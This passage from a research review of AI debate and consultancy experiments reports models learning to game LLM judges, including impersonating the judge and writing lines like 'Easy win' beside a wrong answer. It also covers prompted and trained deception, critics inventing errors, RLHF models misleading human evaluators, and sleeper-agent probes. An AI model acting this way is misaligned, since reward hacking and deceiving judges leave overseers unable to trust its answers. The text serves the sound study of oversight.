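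It began slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67% and soon overtook it. On new problems its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less related to the truth. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to correctness. In terms of the judge's rates of agreement with correct and incorrect solutions, *p_c* and *p_i*, it is

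MCC = (*p_c* − *p_i*) × √[*q*(1 − *q*) / (*w*(1 − *w*))]

where *q* is the share of solutions that are correct and *w* is the share that the judge accepts. Suppose 75% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those and 50% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.80 and the correlation is 0.43. If the model learns to get 80% of its wrong solutions accepted, the reward rises to 0.875 and the correlation drops to 0.13, even though the model is no better at mathematics.

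The model began exploiting the judge early. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge never changed, so the solutions it read must have caused the shorter evaluations.

In one late example, a boss adds nine letters, one at a time, to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be finished or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. After its solution, the model wrote imagined reactions,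 including "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the debate condition) and "Easy win". The real judge retraced the argument and accepted it.

Such tactics seem to carry over easily to new problems. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when a judge gave the reward than when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question.

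### Adding an opponent to the training

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model as a critic. The critic read each solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Its reward was one minus the solver's, so it gained whenever the judge rejected a solution.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% |
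| Judge's approval, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on correct answers. The researchers care more that accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

Some of that stability may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Debate also needed the word limit. In early experiments without one, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, and the researchers think the players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

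The accuracy figures count only final answers. After models in pilot debates reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, Elasky and colleagues decided not to use mathematics problems scored this way.

### Instructions to deceive

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give a convincing but wrong answer and hide its mistake. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak, with or without a critic. The researchers think this was because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate error. Without a critic, the model went on to exploit the judge, as in the ordinary runs.

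The critic's behaviour suggests that training removed this deception only because it reduced the solver's reward. When the researchers told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors in the solver's work. Training didn't correct this, and the judge kept believing the critic. In the main experiment, most critics were told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. They got more reward when the judge rejected a solution, so by late in training they rarely conceded that one was right. Training thus overrode instructions to be honest as well as instructions to deceive.

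The researchers also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whatever that was. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

### Human evaluators and a disputed result

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar split between approval and correctness with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They used one reward model trained on the general preferences of chatbot users and another trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues. They also trained a separate model to write programs, rewarding it for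 passing two simple tests.

Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to check each answer against the story. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The last column below shows how often these evaluators accepted a wrong answer, which is *p_i* for a model that chose its own answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
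|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that column can't come from a shift towards questions on which people are easier to fool. Such a shift complicated the 2024 measurements of open consultancy.

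After training, the QuALITY model invented more convincing evidence and no longer argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the kinds of tests evaluators write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this may come from major bugs in the training. In the QuALITY experiments, the reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw only its opening. They estimate that for nearly 90% of questions, the opening didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Training under these conditions could still make a model more persuasive, but it could hardly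 teach the model to answer correctly.

They reran the general-preferences experiment with a newer model, full stories and different prompts. In the rerun, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy passed 70%. They did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long text.

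The QuALITY experiments are therefore better evidence about a model that has to bluff than about one that knows the answer and hides it. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the training cut short only about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has repeated that experiment with the full descriptions.

### What an assigned liar represents

The models that defended their own solutions were usually giving the best answer they could find. A model assigned to argue for the wrong answer often argues against the answer it would have given, which may make it less persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They kept only questions on which each model's view stayed the same after rewording. Consultants won more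 often when they argued for their own view, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it.

The judge may have shared the consultants' views. The study used only one judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tended to pick the same side of a question whichever side the consultant took. When another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those written against the consultant's own view as clearer and more relevant. Without correct answers, the study also can't measure accuracy. It gives only weak support to the idea that a model assigned a wrong answer is less convincing than one that is sincerely wrong.

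The coin flip also fixes how often the consultant is wrong. In ordinary use, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is (1 − *q*)*p_i*. If *p_i* is 40%, that share is 20% under a coin flip and 10% for a model that is right three-quarters of the time. Adjusting for this difference is easy if *p_i* stays the same. But *p_i* is probably higher on the questions a model gets wrong by itself, as Kenton and colleagues found in 2024, so the adjustment would make the model look safer than it is.

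In assigned consultancy, the judge is also warned that the consultant may be defending a wrong answer. Someone using a model that is nearly always right gets no such warning and has less reason to look for a lie. But suspicion can also reduce accuracy, as it did when the sceptical instructions lowered the Qwen judge's score.

Assigning answers by coin flip leaves out the model's choice of when to deceive, which may be the most important omission for a model with aims of its own. Suppose a judge believes false arguments 20% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 90% of the time on the tenth. The coin flip spreads the lies evenly across the questions and gives a *p_i* of 27%. A model that lied only on the tenth question would succeed 90% of the time, and its honest answers to the other nine would give it a good reputation.

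Current models do adapt their position to information about a judge. When a prompt from Carro and colleagues described a judge who disagreed with a model's view, the model often defended the judge's side instead. But the questions had no correct answer and the prompt described the judge's view, so the result doesn't show that models would lie only on questions a judge can't check.

Honesty training adds another difference, and Khan and colleagues say it leaves unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Kenton and colleagues proposed using helpful-only models in 2024. These would probably concede less and fabricate more readily, so testing them would give a better estimate of how often a capable liar succeeds. They would still be lying on request, about questions the researchers had picked. Switching to helpful-only models may also matter less now that ordinary models lie more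 capably than GPT-4 did.

### A model that is already deceptive

None of these studies started training with a model that had already learned to deceive. Kenton and colleagues came closest in the 2026 experiment where they told the solver to answer wrongly. The result supports part of Roger's case for open consultancy, because the reward pushed the model towards correct answers when those were easier to defend.

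However, the solver could stop following its prompt without losing anything. A model with a lasting aim might give correct answers during training because they earn reward, then go back to deceiving when nobody is scoring it. Its training accuracy would rise in the same way, so the curves from the prompted experiment can't rule this out. The researchers leave learned misalignment to future work.

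One way to study it would be to start with a *sleeper agent*, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its prompt. They could train it as a single advocate and then check its answers with and without a judge scoring them. But work by Wen and colleagues suggests that findings about deception that researchers build in may not generalise. They tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on a sleeper agent that writes flawed programs. An earlier version of the method had separated that model's good and bad behaviour almost perfectly, but the probe did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained programming model.

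The paper concludes that deception arising in training can differ from deception that researchers create on purpose. The programmer may instead have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, in which case it wasn't hiding anything and the probe had nothing to detect.
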